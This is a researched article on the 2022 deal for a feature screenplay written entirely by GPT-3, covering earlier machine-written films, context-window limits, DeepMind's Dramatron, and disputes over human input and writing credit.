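# The 2022 deal for a feature screenplay written entirely by AI

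## What was announced, by whom and when

In late 2022 Stephen Follows, a film data analyst, announced that he and a physicist, Eliel Camargo-Molina, had a deal with a Hollywood producer for a feature-length screenplay written entirely by artificial intelligence. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, was to write the script. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which allows it to write. The contract was a development deal, in which the producer pays the writers to develop a script in stages and may stop after any stage. A few people had already shot short films from machine-written scripts. Follows and Camargo-Molina wanted to find out whether a model could write a full-length one under professional screenwriters' working conditions.

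In *How we got hired to create an AI-generated feature film screenplay*, Follows described the buyer as an established Hollywood producer and said that the deal followed the rates and terms of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers. Neither he, Camargo-Molina nor the AI belonged to the Guild. The two men had decided that the model would do everything from the first idea to the last line of dialogue. They would not choose a genre, an audience or a budget, and no human would select among the model's outputs, edit them or give feedback. Follows conceded that people could dispute the phrase "no human input", since he and Camargo-Molina had written the code that sent the model its instructions, and somebody who builds such a system has arguably contributed to its output.

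Follows presented the project as an experiment that the two men would conduct in public, as far as the contract allowed. When a reader asked why they didn't just post the finished screenplay, he replied that the purpose was to share the process. The two would speak the following week at the Future of Film summit, an industry event about changes in film-making, and a podcast would follow a month later.

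### The two men

Follows had by then spent about a decade studying the film industry and publishing his findings for film-makers. He also ran Catsnake, an agency that uses storytelling to raise money for charities. He had written scripts too, and his biography on Udemy, a site for online courses, mentions wins at two short-film competitions. Camargo-Molina's background was in physics. According to *Eliel Camargo-Molina*, a profile from SCAS, the Swedish research institute where he held a fellowship in 2022–23, he took his doctorate at Würzburg in 2015 and then held posts at Lund, Imperial College London and Uppsala. He is interested in why the universe is stable, which is a useful test of theories about particles because many of them predict that it shouldn't be. He had also co-founded an Art and Science Initiative and made an exhibit for the Science Museum in London.

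In *AI WRITES MOVIES*, the first episode of their podcast *Authored by AI*, Follows and Camargo-Molina described how they started. They had met a couple of years earlier and talked over Zoom during the pandemic. Camargo-Molina had heard that OpenAI was limiting access to a new model because it was too powerful, which he thought was the sort of thing scientists say to frighten people. He applied for access, hoping to show that it was "a bunch of bullshit". It wasn't, and Follows began to receive alarmed WhatsApp messages. Camargo-Molina came to believe the model might write a film because it could revise a story it had just produced, for example by making a character angrier when asked. Follows knew that most professional screenwriting is rewriting.

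Camargo-Molina said in that episode only that the route from there to a producer had been organic and almost magical. Follows joked that his friend had taken "the traditional route" into Hollywood, through theoretical physics. Camargo-Molina replied that it was apparently easier than becoming a full-time professor.

### The date

The post is undated, but it almost certainly appeared by the end of 2022. In it, Follows wrote that he had been working in secret for the past six months. In *My history with AI*, the screenwriter John August (2023) recalled that Follows contacted him in June 2022 to say that he and a friend were trying to write a screenplay with AI. If the project began in June or earlier, the six months would have ended by December.

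The announcement can't be much earlier than the second half of 2022. In *WE SHOW IT TO A PRO*, the podcast's second episode, Follows and Camargo Molina talked to Dave Reynolds, a co-writer of *Finding Nemo*. Follows mentioned that Reynolds was writing a Garfield film due the year after next. That film reached cinemas in 2024, which puts the recording in 2022. Follows also told Reynolds that Camargo Molina had got access to the model "earlier in this year". Six months' work from then would have ended between summer and Christmas. The later part of that range loosely fits the summit's calendar, but the evidence is from two years earlier, when the edition covered by befores & afters' *Event preview* (2020) ran from 18 to 20 November. The exact dates of the post and the talk are unknown.

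The podcast seems to have come out later than Follows had hoped. TuneIn's episode listing for *Authored by AI* gives 27 February 2023 for all of the first four episodes. The recordings are older, since in the first one Camargo-Molina says the earliest experiments in AI screenwriting, which date from 2016, were six years ago.

The announcement came before May 2023, so a date of November 2026 is wrong. August was already writing about the project as past in May 2023, and by then the podcast that the post had promised for the following month had been out for more than two months.

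### What the producer had ordered

The six months are the time the two men had already spent on the experiment when Follows wrote about it, not the length of the contract, which the post doesn't give. Despite the headline, the producer had not ordered a finished screenplay. In a reply to a reader, Follows explained that the first half of the time and money went on a ten-page treatment, a prose outline of the story, and that nobody had guaranteed a script after that. The producer could read the treatment and decline to pay for even a first draft.

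Hollywood ordinarily buys scripts in stages. A project begins with a pitch, an idea short enough to explain in a meeting. If the producer likes it, the writer expands it into a treatment, where the plot is still easy to change. The writer then turns the treatment into a first draft of the screenplay, with scenes and dialogue. At every stage, the producer and others send notes, which are criticisms and requests for changes, and the writer revises, often several times. Another writer may polish the final draft.

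Writers do much of their early work unpaid. Reynolds told Follows and Camargo Molina about a producer who had once wanted a film about the turtles of the Galapagos. The film could be animated and the turtles could talk, but the producer had no other ideas for it. Writers were expected to invent the rest without pay, in the hope of getting the job, and then hear that it wasn't what the producer had in mind. A deal that paid two newcomers for a treatment was therefore a real commitment by somebody, even if it covered only ten pages. It is less clear whether the producer in this deal had heard a story before signing. The experiment's rules required the model to supply the idea, so the two men may have sold the method before they had a plot.

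The Guild consists of two unions, West and East, which bargain together with the studios over a collective contract known as the basic agreement, or MBA. The agreement sets minimum pay, working conditions and rules on who gets credit. It also provides for residuals, the payments that writers receive when a film is reused after its first release. Reynolds said that someone who wrote a very good film twelve years ago and has sold nothing since may be living on residuals and keeping health insurance through them.

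A company that has signed the basic agreement, known as a signatory, must follow it when hiring writers. August remembers the two men telling him that their producer was a signatory. If so, Guild terms were probably more of an obligation than Follows's remark about "following their standard deal" suggests, provided the two men counted as writers. Their lawyers arranged that by treating the model as a tool like a word processor. Follows told Reynolds that they were being paid the Guild's minimums and were spending the money on the podcast.

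### What kind of writer GPT-3 was

*AI THAT WRITES 101*, by Follows and Camargo-Molina, splices together explanations from researchers they interviewed, a couple a week, while developing the script. Amandalynne Paullada, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared training a model to repeatedly showing someone a sequence of cards with words on them, asking for the next word and rewarding a right answer. The model is made up entirely of numbers called weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Every wrong guess in training pushes some weights up and others down, so that the next guess will be a little better.

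The model writes by using the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Magnus Sahlgren, of the research centre AI Sweden, found this slightly annoying as a linguist, because it is the most naive way to train a language model and, in his view, has essentially not changed since 1990. But Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that guessing well is hard. To choose between "he" and "she" in the middle of a story, a model has to keep track of which character the sentence is about. That is why a program built only to guess the next word can end up doing something like storytelling.

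A prompt is the text a person gives the model to start from, and with GPT-3 it could be a plain instruction. Follows and Camargo-Molina, in their session with Reynolds, asked it for five film pitches about a dyslexic baker who falls in love with a woman he is allergic to. One was titled "Flour Power", a pun nobody had requested. They told the model to develop that pitch, and it made the baker allergic to flour. Camargo-Molina asked how he could bake, and it answered that he used alternative ingredients. Reynolds called the session one of the better development meetings he'd had in Hollywood in a while.

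That session shows how prompting works, but it doesn't represent how the project was done. Three people took part, choosing the best pitch and catching mistakes, and the two men had forbidden themselves that kind of help. For the real script they used a prompt chain, a program that sends the model a series of instructions and feeds each answer into the next, so that GPT-3 wrote the notes as well as the story.

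A language model can take into account only a certain amount of text at a time, called its context window. Camargo-Molina put GPT-3's at about 3,000 words, against perhaps fifty for the models behind the first machine-written shorts. That was still far too small for a feature screenplay, which runs to about a hundred pages and 20,000 words. By the middle of the film, the opening would have fallen outside the window unless the program had some way to bring it back. Even a ten-page treatment would roughly fill the window. One reader of Follows's post, who had worked on AI-written scenes for the *Stargate* series, commented that keeping such scripts coherent had proved difficult beyond two or three pages, and asked how the pair had solved the problem.

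### What rests on their word

The deal kept the producer's name and the contents of the script secret. The two men had also assigned the rights in the script to the producer, so they could not publish it themselves. They were free to discuss their methods and the questions the project raised, and had done so with around fifty people for the podcast by the time they recorded its first episode.

Nearly everything known about the contract therefore comes from the two people who signed it, and neither Follows's Udemy biography nor the SCAS profile independently confirms it. The biography repeats that he has a development deal on Guild terms, but with a "working producer", a more modest phrase than the one in the post. The profile mentions the podcast and its journey towards a first AI-written feature, but no deal.

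August is the only outsider who has described the project firsthand. Follows and Camargo-Molina shared their screen with him, and he watched GPT-3 generate screenplay scenes, which he thought were worse than the work of first-year film students. So the experiment was real and under way in the middle of 2022. However, he reports only what the two men told him about the producer, and he doesn't claim to have seen a contract or learned a name. He says he raised his worries with them in an interview for the podcast, but Follows's page for the series doesn't list him as a guest on any of its five episodes.

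None of this gives much reason to think the deal was invented. It would have been a strange thing to make up and then tell John August, who took it seriously enough to alert the Guild. The claim that no human selected or edited anything is harder to accept on trust, because it concerns what the two men did in private over several months, and nobody outside the deal can compare the script with the model's output.

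## Films from machine-written scripts before the deal, 2016 to 2022

When Follows and Camargo-Molina began their project, probably the best-known film with a machine-written script was *Sunspring*, a science fiction short from 2016. Follows knew its director, Oscar Sharp, and based his idea of what a machine could write largely on that film. In the first episode of their podcast, Follows and Camargo-Molina retold Sharp's account of meeting Hollywood producers, who were excited to hear that an AI could write a film and asked him for a script. After he generated one, they would ask whether he could make it good, and he had to tell them no.

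### Making *Sunspring*

Sharp met Ross Goodwin at New York University, where Sharp studied film and Goodwin studied technology and the arts. Goodwin had once written proclamations for the White House and now wrote programs that produced text. They first tried to generate screenplays with something close to hand-made rules. Sharp explained the standard theories of plot to Goodwin, from the folklorist Vladimir Propp to the screenwriting teacher Syd Field, but none of them helped.

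They had more luck with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Goodwin used an older kind called long short-term memory (LSTM) and trained it on science fiction scripts, including all of *The X-Files*. Cohn (2021), in *The Scientist of the Holy Ghost*, puts the number of scripts in the dozens, and Big Think's *AI Computer Wrote This Movie, and It’s, Uh, Interesting* puts it in the hundreds. The figures may differ only in whether they count each television episode as a separate script.

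Sharp and Goodwin made the film for a contest at the Sci-Fi London festival, which gives entrants 48 hours to make a film using required props and lines of dialogue. They gave the network the required opening line and a few other compulsory items to start from, and the cast stood around the printer while the script came out. According to Nautilus' *Best Screenplay Goes to the Algorithms*, Sharp handed out the three parts at random. He cut some lines to fit the contest's five-minute limit (the published film runs nine) and dropped a scene that called for a truck because they didn't have one. Goodwin told the magazine that Sharp had not edited the script for consistency, and the actors spoke the lines exactly as written. For the song near the end, though, the musicians chose whichever machine-written lyrics suited their music.

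The credits, which the arts organisation Ars Electronica reproduces, list the network as the writer, under the name Benjamin, and Goodwin as "Writer of Writer".

### One letter at a time

Goodwin (2016) explained that his software, Char-RNN, predicts the next character, meaning a letter, a space or a punctuation mark. Sharp compares the network to autocomplete and describes it as guessing word by word, much as GPT-3 does, but it worked in smaller steps. It therefore had to learn spelling from its examples before it could learn anything about grammar or the layout of a script. The networks Goodwin was training that spring had at most about 85 million weights, roughly one two-thousandth as many as GPT-3.

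An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running numerical summary of it, which it updates at every character. Gates in the network control how much of the old summary survives each update. In principle, a fact from page one could survive to page five, but the training makes this unlikely because Char-RNN learns from stretches of text of a fixed length. Its documentation, which Goodwin quotes, warns that the network may not find connections that span more characters than that. The network can usually learn how the end of a sentence fits its beginning, but it may not learn to connect a quarrel in a script with its cause ten pages earlier.

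Camargo-Molina's figure of about fifty words for models like this one is a rough estimate, and an LSTM's memory has no sharp cutoff, but the figure fits the script. Cohn quotes a stage direction of about a hundred words in which a man pulls a camera over to his back and stares at it, is suddenly on the phone, puts a shotgun in his mouth, sees a black hole in the floor, protects somebody, and looks at a bag and cries. The sentences are grammatical, and some of them follow from the one before, but the camera and the shotgun have dropped out of the story by the time he cries.

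The person running the network also sets its temperature, which controls how far it strays from the most likely next character. Goodwin found that a low temperature gave repetitive but grammatical text, while a high one gave more surprising text with more mistakes, including invented words. The setting affects only how each character is chosen, so adjusting it cannot produce a plot.

The characters in *Sunspring* also say repeatedly that they don't know what is going on. Goodwin took this as a pattern from science fiction, where people are often trying to understand their surroundings. Cohn is unconvinced, because these characters show no desire to find out. The program may have produced these lines because they fit almost anywhere in a script, which makes them likely choices when there is little context. Goodwin had earlier trained a different network to supply dialogue for still frames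 from *The X-Files*, and it repeatedly produced similar lines, such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure what you want".

### What the director and actors added

Cohn compared the script with the finished film and found that much of the apparent story came from people. The film plays as a love triangle. A woman touches one man romantically while shouting at another, and soon afterwards the second man is standing over the first man's body. Nothing in the script suggests a love triangle, and in the stage direction for the supposed murder, a man comes up behind another "to protect him". Because the text made no sense, the film-makers relied on betrayal and murder, which audiences already know how to follow.

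They did the same with single lines. In the script, one character fights "the security force of the particles of a transmission on his face". In the film, he picks up a tablet, it scans his face and he laughs. The script also directs the hero to pull the camera, and the film then shows that he is holding nothing, which FlowingData's *Sci-fi short film scripted by machine learning algorithm* (2016) calls "a brilliant human interpretation".

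Cohn concludes that the audience is watching people try to make sense of a screenplay, rather than the screenplay itself. That was no use to the producers, because although Sharp and his cast could perform nine minutes of nonsense with style and conviction, a producer who bought another script from the same network would have got only the nonsense. The team's next short, *It's No Game* (2017), is weaker evidence of what the program could do alone, because Futurism's *AI Wrote This Short Sci-Fi Film Starring David Hasselhoff* names Sharp as a writer alongside the program.

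### *Solicitors* and GPT-3

In 2020 Jacob Vaus and Eli Weiss, film students at Chapman University in California, made a short called *Solicitors* with GPT-3. Vaus told Digital Trends (*A.I. creativity is improving fast. This hilarious GPT3-generated film is proof*) that he had found Shortly Read, a GPT-3 writing tool for people with writer's block, while bored in a Zoom class. The user types a beginning and presses a button, and the tool continues the text. Vaus typed a screenplay scene heading, with a place and a time of day, and the tool continued in screenplay format.

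The students wrote the first twenty seconds of *Solicitors*. A woman is reading on a couch when a sweaty young man knocks at the door. He says he is a Jehovah's Witness, and she replies that she doesn't talk to solicitors. GPT-3 wrote everything from about that point, including the twist at the end. The visitor explains that he was a drug dealer who died in a car chase, and that God has promised to bring him back to life if he comes to this door and tells his story. The woman asks him in for dinner, but by the end of the film she has shot him.

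The plot is silly, but the man has a reason for being at the door and events have causes, unlike in *Sunspring*. Vaus was struck by how the script returned to details from the beginning in a way that both made sense and was nonsensical.

He and Weiss went on making films and other experiments under the name Calamity AI, and their work shows how much a person can shape a script without writing any more of it. *AI Generated Script* (Koss, 2022) gives the makers' own account of another short, *Date Night*. They typed in a description of a couple, Benny and Julia, drinking wine at a long table, and a line in which Benny proposes a game. They then used GPT-3 to generate three continuations. In one Benny stabs Julia, in another he vanishes and she searches for him, and in the third he hypnotises her and dances on the table. GPT-3 wrote everything after the opening, but the students chose which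 story to film, and they picked the third. Follows and Camargo-Molina ruled out this kind of choice in their own experiment.

Even the version the students chose is not always coherent. The characters' moods swing for no reason. Towards the end, Julia says she thinks they are in a movie, and Benny asks her what it's about.

Vaus described the same weakness to Follows and Camargo-Molina. He said GPT-3 was good at beginnings. It could set a scene and find something to start the story, such as a family leaving on vacation, but later it would lose track of where the scene was or who was talking. He compared this to a dream in which you are talking to your mother, look away, and find that she is now your brother. One would expect this of a program that writes by continuing a text, because the longer the script gets, the more there is to contradict.

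The actors still had to make sense of the result. Ashton Herrild, who played the visitor, told Digital Trends that in the script "there wasn't any underlying meaning to find — only to bestow". Vaus thought that viewers who didn't know about the AI would take *Solicitors* for an absurd dark comedy by a slightly strange director. He also agreed with Camargo-Molina that people in the film industry liked the shorts partly because the scripts were so wacky, and might be less friendly once the scripts got good. Sharp similarly compared *Sunspring*'s success to that of a video of a robot falling over. Producers of ordinary feature films can't count on turning a machine's mistakes into jokes, as a surreal short can.

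### Which film came first

Cohn calls *Sunspring* the first film written entirely by an AI program, and Sharp's biography in InterPlanetary Festival's *Oscar Sharp* makes the same claim. Whether it is true depends on what "written" means. A program produced nearly all the words of both *Sunspring* and *Solicitors*. Nobody planned the story of *Sunspring* before the script came out of the printer, and Sharp and his actors made a story from it afterwards. GPT-3 supplied the events of *Solicitors* by continuing the students' opening, but nothing suggests that it worked from an outline. People decided what the lines meant in both films.

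A computer wrote a script in 1960, if writing means producing something actors can perform. *TX-0 Digital Computer Developed at MIT Writes Western Drama* (1960), a press release, announced that the machine had written two Westerns for a CBS television programme after "coaching" from the computer scientist Douglas Ross and his colleagues. The Computer History Museum's *Early Frontiers for Computer Creativity* explains that Ross and Harrison Morse had written a program that built simple scripts from a set of rules, and that the hard part was finding rules that made the scripts actable. The museum's *What Happened on October 26th* describes a silent shoot-out with a line of direction for every action, down to the movement of an actor's hand. These scripts were coherent because people had worked out in advance what could happen in them. *Sunspring* had dialogue and was written without such rules,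 so it can still be described, more narrowly, as the first film from a script by a program that learned to write from examples.

In No Film School's *How We Used Artificial Intelligence to Write a Crowdpleaser Horror Script* (2016), the makers of an earlier feature, *Impossible Things*, called it the first AI co-written feature-length film. Their software had learned from thousands of plot summaries and the films' box office results. It generated the premise and the essential plot points, as CIO's *AI just co-wrote its first horror movie* reports, and suggested what kinds of actors would make the film more appealing. It apparently wrote no dialogue, and Gizmodo's *Watch the Teaser for the ‘World’s First A.I. Co-Written Feature’* also suggests this. *Impossible Things* is therefore almost the reverse of *Sunspring*, since software supplied much of the plot and people seem to have written the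 words.

Two companies acquired the screenplay *Impossible Things* in September 2016, six years before Follows announced his deal. BroadwayWorld's *Concourse Media and Productivity Acquire A.I. Written Screenplay IMPOSSIBLE THINGS* (2016) expands "A.I." as "augmented intelligence", which normally means software that helps people do a job, so the screenplay may not be an exact precedent for one written entirely by AI. Herald Goa later reported that the film was in production for release in 2019.

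Camargo-Molina said on a podcast that he and Follows were trying to write the first feature film using an AI. Given *Impossible Things*, that claim is too broad. Follows was more careful, saying that very few people had done it. Their project still went well beyond the earlier films, because they wanted one model to supply both the plot and the words for a full-length script. Peter Luisi's *The Last Screenwriter*, a feature that credits ChatGPT as its writer, didn't appear until 2024.

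Camargo-Molina thought GPT-3 could write a feature screenplay partly because it could write computer code. Code works only if what the programmer defines at the start is used correctly later, and he saw that as the same kind of coherence a story needs. GPT-3 could also take in far more text than an LSTM and find faults in its own drafts. But the films that existed by then were weak evidence that it could write a feature. *Solicitors* lasts under four minutes, so its script would usually be perhaps 800 words, short enough for the model to take in at once. A feature is about 25 times as long, and Vaus was already seeing GPT-3 lose track of where it was in scripts for shorts.

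## How the two men got GPT-3 to write without a human editor

Jacob Vaus and Eli Weiss could work around GPT-3's lapses by keeping their films short and picking the continuation they liked best. Follows and Camargo-Molina had a deal for a feature and had ruled out making any selections themselves, so their program had to get GPT-3 to edit as well as write a script several times longer than the model could process at once.

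### The loop

Follows described the program as a series of commands in the programming language Python, each giving GPT-3 one task. The first task is to come up with a film idea, and the next is to develop it. The program then prompts GPT-3 for notes on the result, sends those notes back with an instruction to carry them out, and repeats the process. Follows wrote only that the program does such tasks "many times".

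GPT-3 keeps nothing from one request to the next, and using it doesn't change its weights, so each request must include everything the task depends on. To get a second draft of an outline, the program has to send the first draft, the notes and an instruction to revise. GPT-3 then continues that text with a new outline.

In their early experiments, Follows and Camargo-Molina found that GPT-3 was pretty good at identifying what was wrong with a piece of writing. Follows said that repeated rounds of notes produced much better work than the first attempt. This is plausible because GPT-3 writes from beginning to end and can't go back, so it has to write the opening before there is an ending for it to fit. The request for notes includes the whole story, so the model can check the beginning against the ending.

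But the same model writes both the story and the notes, so it may miss the same mistake twice. Nothing in the process, as Follows describes it, checks whether a note is right or whether a rewrite fixes one scene but breaks another. Extra rounds could make a story worse, or just blander. Camargo-Molina had earlier used GPT-3 to write two paragraphs of a successful grant proposal, linking his research to biology and chemistry, and had checked that they were true before pasting them in. The film project's rules did not allow a check like that.

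The claim that the loop improved the writing is based on the two men's impression. They did not publish a first draft and a fifth draft for readers to compare, and the scenes August saw did not impress him.

Neither the post nor the first three podcast episodes give the code, the wording of the prompts, the version of GPT-3, the number of rounds or what made the program stop. The two men also don't explain how one idea was chosen if GPT-3 offered several at the start. It is unclear whether the model's criticism was open-ended or limited to set questions, such as whether the hero wants anything. Someone could build a similar program from Follows's description, but couldn't repeat the experiment.

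### Fitting a feature into 3,000 words

Camargo-Molina's estimate that GPT-3 could hold about 3,000 words is consistent with the limits of the model's later versions. OpenAI measures the context window in tokens, and its *What are tokens?* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The company's GPT-3-era reference for programmers, which nashid.noor quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification for max_tokens*, gave a limit of 2,048 tokens for most models and 4,096 for the newest. The documentation for one later model, text-davinci-003, gave 4,000, and a user asked which figure was right in the thread *Does the text-davinci-003 model support 4000 or 4096 tokens?* Both figures come to about 3,000 words. The older limit comes to only about 1,500, so the two men were probably using one of the newer versions.

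The prompt and the answer share the context window. In another forum thread, *Not allowed to have all 8192 tokens*, a user quoted OpenAI's example that with a limit of 4,097 tokens, a prompt of 4,000 leaves 97 for the answer. That is about 70 words, so a program that nearly filled the window with the script would get back only a few lines of dialogue.

A screenplay of 20,000 words comes to roughly 27,000 tokens, between six and seven times the larger limit. The real figure is probably a little higher, since the rule of thumb is for ordinary prose and a script is full of indents and names in capitals. Suppose that the film has 25 scenes of 800 words each, and the program is about to ask for scene 20. It might divide the window like this:

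| Use of the window | Words |
|---|---|
| The new scene | 800 |
| Instructions | 200 |
| Outline of the whole film | 800 |
| Descriptions of the characters | 300 |
| Scene 19 in full | 800 |
| Left over | 100 |

These numbers are only an illustration, but the same limit applies to any other division. The prompt for scene 20 would include the outline, which has 32 words for each scene, but none of the 14,400 words in the first 18 scenes.

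The idea has to become an outline before any scenes are written. If the program just asked GPT-3 to keep continuing the script, the opening would start to drop out of GPT-3's context window by about page 15, and the model would have no planned ending to work from. An outline provides a short version of the ending before the first scene is written, and the program can send that version with every request.

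Many details from one scene don't reach the later ones. Suppose that in scene 3 a woman tells her brother she spent the night at the hospital, while wearing a coat she claims to have lost. An outline might have room for her visit and the lie, but probably not for the coat. If GPT-3 made up the coat while writing the scene, the outline wouldn't include it, because the outline was written first. The program could also have the model summarise each finished scene and pass those summaries forward. But they would have to be short too, and the model would have to predict which details a later scene would need. If the summary left out the coat, the brother couldn't recognise it in scene 20.

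Rewriting left even less room, because the old version and the new one both had to fit. With 200 words reserved for notes and instructions, GPT-3 could revise at most about 1,400 words at once, or seven pages of script. Even the ten-page treatment, at some 300 words a page, was too long to revise in a single request.

GPT-3 also could not read the finished screenplay and give notes on it. A human script editor can notice that the middle of a film drags, but GPT-3 could judge the middle only from a summary, which is too short to show that problem. Notes on structure were therefore most useful at the treatment stage, before any scenes had been written that might have to be discarded. Hollywood usually pays for a treatment first, which suited GPT-3 quite well.

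Token limits have since largely stopped being a problem. OpenAI now lists limits of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens for its larger models, enough for several drafts of a feature at once.

### Dramatron

Follows and Camargo-Molina don't explain in the post or those episodes how their program divided up the script. The closest published method from that year is Dramatron, a system from the AI company DeepMind. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) built it to get around the same limit and describe it in *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens, but noted that other models, such as GPT-3, would also work.

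Dramatron writes in three layers. The top layer is the log line, a sentence or so that gives the central conflict, which a person has to write. The model uses the log line to generate a title and a list of characters, and then a plot, which is a series of scene summaries. Each summary gives a location, the scene's position in the story (the climax, for example) and a sentence or two on what happens. The middle layer consists of the characters, the plot and a description of each location.

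The bottom layer is the dialogue. For each scene, the program sends the model the log line, the location, descriptions of the scene's characters, and summaries of that scene and the one before it. The whole plot is short enough to fit in the model's context window, so the last scene can resolve something from the first.

Mirowski and colleagues tested Dramatron with 15 theatre and film professionals, whom they paid £100 an hour. Each spent about two hours writing a script with it and talking about the experience. They could change the model's text at any layer or ask for another version. Of the 13 who then filled in a questionnaire, 92% said the system had surprised them and 84% found it helpful, but only 46% were proud of the result, and more than half didn't feel that the script was theirs.

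Thirteen of the 15 participants were enthusiastic about building a script in layers, and the plot outline was the part participants edited least. They complained that the dialogue was repetitive (one got a whole scene about a broken boiler) and that characters stated exactly what they wanted. Several found the female characters thin or sexist.

They also noticed that one scene often didn't follow from the last. The model generated each scene's dialogue without the earlier dialogue as input, and one participant called the result "jarring". This is the same problem as the coat, and it appeared even in scripts that people could correct as they went along.

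The study is weaker evidence about scripts that nobody corrects. Mirowski and colleagues say Dramatron can turn a log line into a whole script without human help, but the questionnaire asked people about writing with it. No comparison group used the same model without the layers, so it is hard to know how much the layers contributed. The researchers also changed the system between sessions in response to complaints, which was sensible for a writing tool but means the participants didn't all judge the same version.

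In August 2022 a theatre company performed five of the scripts at the Edmonton fringe festival. A participant in the study edited them and directed the show. The actors read the first half of each script aloud, without seeing it beforehand, and improvised the rest. Two reviewers liked the show, and both gave the actors a good share of the credit, much as Cohn had with *Sunspring*.

One of the professionals asked the researchers whether they had tried giving notes to Dramatron. A user could rewrite its text or ask for a new version, but the published method has no step in which the model criticises its own work. Follows and Camargo-Molina had built their program around that kind of self-criticism. Dramatron is therefore better evidence for how a program could turn an idea into a long script than for whether a model can tell that the script is bad.

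### "Flour Power"

The best public record of GPT-3 responding to criticism is Follows and Camargo Molina's demonstration for Dave Reynolds. This time, people gave the notes. Follows asked Reynolds for a genre and a situation, partly to prove that nobody was secretly typing the responses. Reynolds suggested the romantic comedy about the dyslexic baker and the woman he is allergic to.

Only two of GPT-3's five pitches kept both the dyslexic baker and his allergy to the woman. In a third, the woman was allergic to love. A fourth gave her "a severe case of butterflies" and left out the allergy, and the last had a man who was allergic to sugar. Follows remarked that the model might have got confused. Reynolds chose "Flour Power", one of the two that had followed the request.

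In developing the pitch, GPT-3 repeated that the baker was allergic to the woman and named the pair Ian and Hannah, but a few lines later it wrote that Ian was allergic to flour. When Camargo-Molina asked about this, GPT-3 responded with alternative ingredients, and Follows pointed out that gluten-free bakeries exist.

The repair was quick and sensible, but it left a bigger mistake in place. Reynolds's idea that the man was allergic to the woman had disappeared from the story. Nobody brought it up again, and GPT-3's output didn't return to it. The whole exchange was a few hundred words long, so the idea was still well inside the context window, and a larger window would not have prevented the mistake.

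Reynolds objected instead that if the baker was dyslexic, the story had to use it, just as a gun that appears in a film has to go off. Asked how the dyslexia would cause problems for Hannah, GPT-3 wrote that Ian spoke with his words out of order and that she struggled to read his recipes. Camargo-Molina then asked for a funny scene. In GPT-3's version, Ian mixes up day and night and bangs on Hannah's door until she takes him for a burglar and calls the police. Dyslexia mainly affects reading and spelling, but GPT-3 portrayed it as a kind of general confusion.

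Reynolds's own suggestions were better. He proposed setting the film in the 1980s, before smartphones, and making Ian a French baker who can't speak English, which would add a language barrier to the dyslexia. He also suggested that Ian hold a cake in the scene with the police. Follows admitted that the model's ideas weren't the best, but pointed out that the conversation had taken only two or three minutes.

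The project's own rules forbade people from doing this prompting and choosing, and a program to replace them would be hard to write. Camargo-Molina asked about this particular baker, but a program written before the story exists can include only general questions, such as whether anything in the outline contradicts anything else. GPT-3 would then have to find the problem with the flour by itself. The men could have tested this on the spot by asking it for notes on "Flour Power" without a hint, but the episode contains no such test.

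### Was there "no human input"?

When Reynolds asked whether every word of the script would be the AI's, Follows answered "Yes and no". He then confirmed that nobody would come in to polish the script, because the project was a science experiment. In the post, Follows had admitted doubt about the code.

In writing it, he and Camargo-Molina chose the model, the tasks, their order and the wording of each instruction. They also had to decide how many rounds of notes there would be, or write a rule for ending them.

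Still, there is a decent case that this isn't authorship. By Follows's description, the instructions contain no story, and the same commands could produce a horror film or a comedy. A producer who orders a script, insists on three rewrites and sets a deadline makes similar decisions, but wouldn't normally be credited as the writer. If the two men had fixed their program in advance, run it once and handed over whatever came out, it would be fair to say that GPT-3 had made up the film.

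Instructions that don't mention a story can still shape it. A program that always checks whether the hero has a clear goal will tend to produce heroes with clear goals. Dramatron's prompts included a worked example, from either the Greek tragedy *Medea* or science fiction films, and called for scenes that followed a traditional Western plot. The program also automatically discarded dialogue when the same passage came up too many times. This required no editor at the time, though someone had decided beforehand what counted as bad writing. Two playwrights in the DeepMind study objected to the order of the steps, because Dramatron starts with the characters and they often find theirs last.

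The way the two men developed their program is a more serious problem for the claim. They were three or four weeks into the treatment when they recorded the session with Reynolds. Follows compared the work to engineering, where something keeps failing until it suddenly works. In Follows and Camargo-Molina's episode on how language models work, Follows said that they told each researcher they interviewed about their latest problems and successes, and got free advice on how to write the script.

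The two men probably couldn't have done any of this without reading what GPT-3 wrote, judging whether it was good, and changing the code when it wasn't. That is human feedback, even if it went to the program and never directly to the model. If they reworded an instruction because a story was dull, they had in effect rejected that story. So the claim that "at no point" was there human selection, editing or feedback is too strong, though it could be true of the final run.

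Even that depends on how many final runs there were, and neither the post nor the episodes give a number. If the program produced five treatments and the two men sent the producer the best one, they were doing what Vaus and Weiss did when they picked the hypnotism ending for *Date Night*.

The two men could have made the claim much easier to test. They could have frozen the code, announced how many times they would run it, and kept a log for somebody outside the project to check. It would also have helped to run the same program twenty times. Because the instructions would be identical each time, they couldn't account for differences between the stories, though they might account for what all the stories had in common. Even while keeping the script secret, the men could have run the program again for an audience on a story the producer didn't own.

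Reynolds thought that whoever feeds the model has to be its co-writer. The term fits Reynolds, who had just given the model a dyslexic baker as a character. If Follows and Camargo-Molina kept to their rules, they supplied no characters, plot or dialogue, so it fits them less well. They built the system that wrote the script and almost certainly adjusted it until they liked the results, so Ross Goodwin's credit on *Sunspring*, "Writer of Writer", would suit them better.

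## The contract and who owns the script

The contract had no place for a credit like "Writer of Writer". When Follows and Camargo-Molina talked to Dave Reynolds, Follows said their lawyers were probably the first in the world to have to contract writers with an AI under Guild rules. The lawyers' answer was that "there is no AI", so the two men were the contracted writers and would get the writing credit if anyone made the film. In the first episode they recorded, Follows wondered whether that made them the first people to steal credit from an AI. They would also get the Guild's minimum pay and benefits, and they would sign over the copyright.

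GPT-3 was only a piece of software in this arrangement. Follows compared it to Microsoft Word, saying "Anything you write you own." Microsoft has no claim on a novel written in Word, and OpenAI apparently wanted none on the script. OpenAI has since taken that position publicly, telling UK officials that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs", according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

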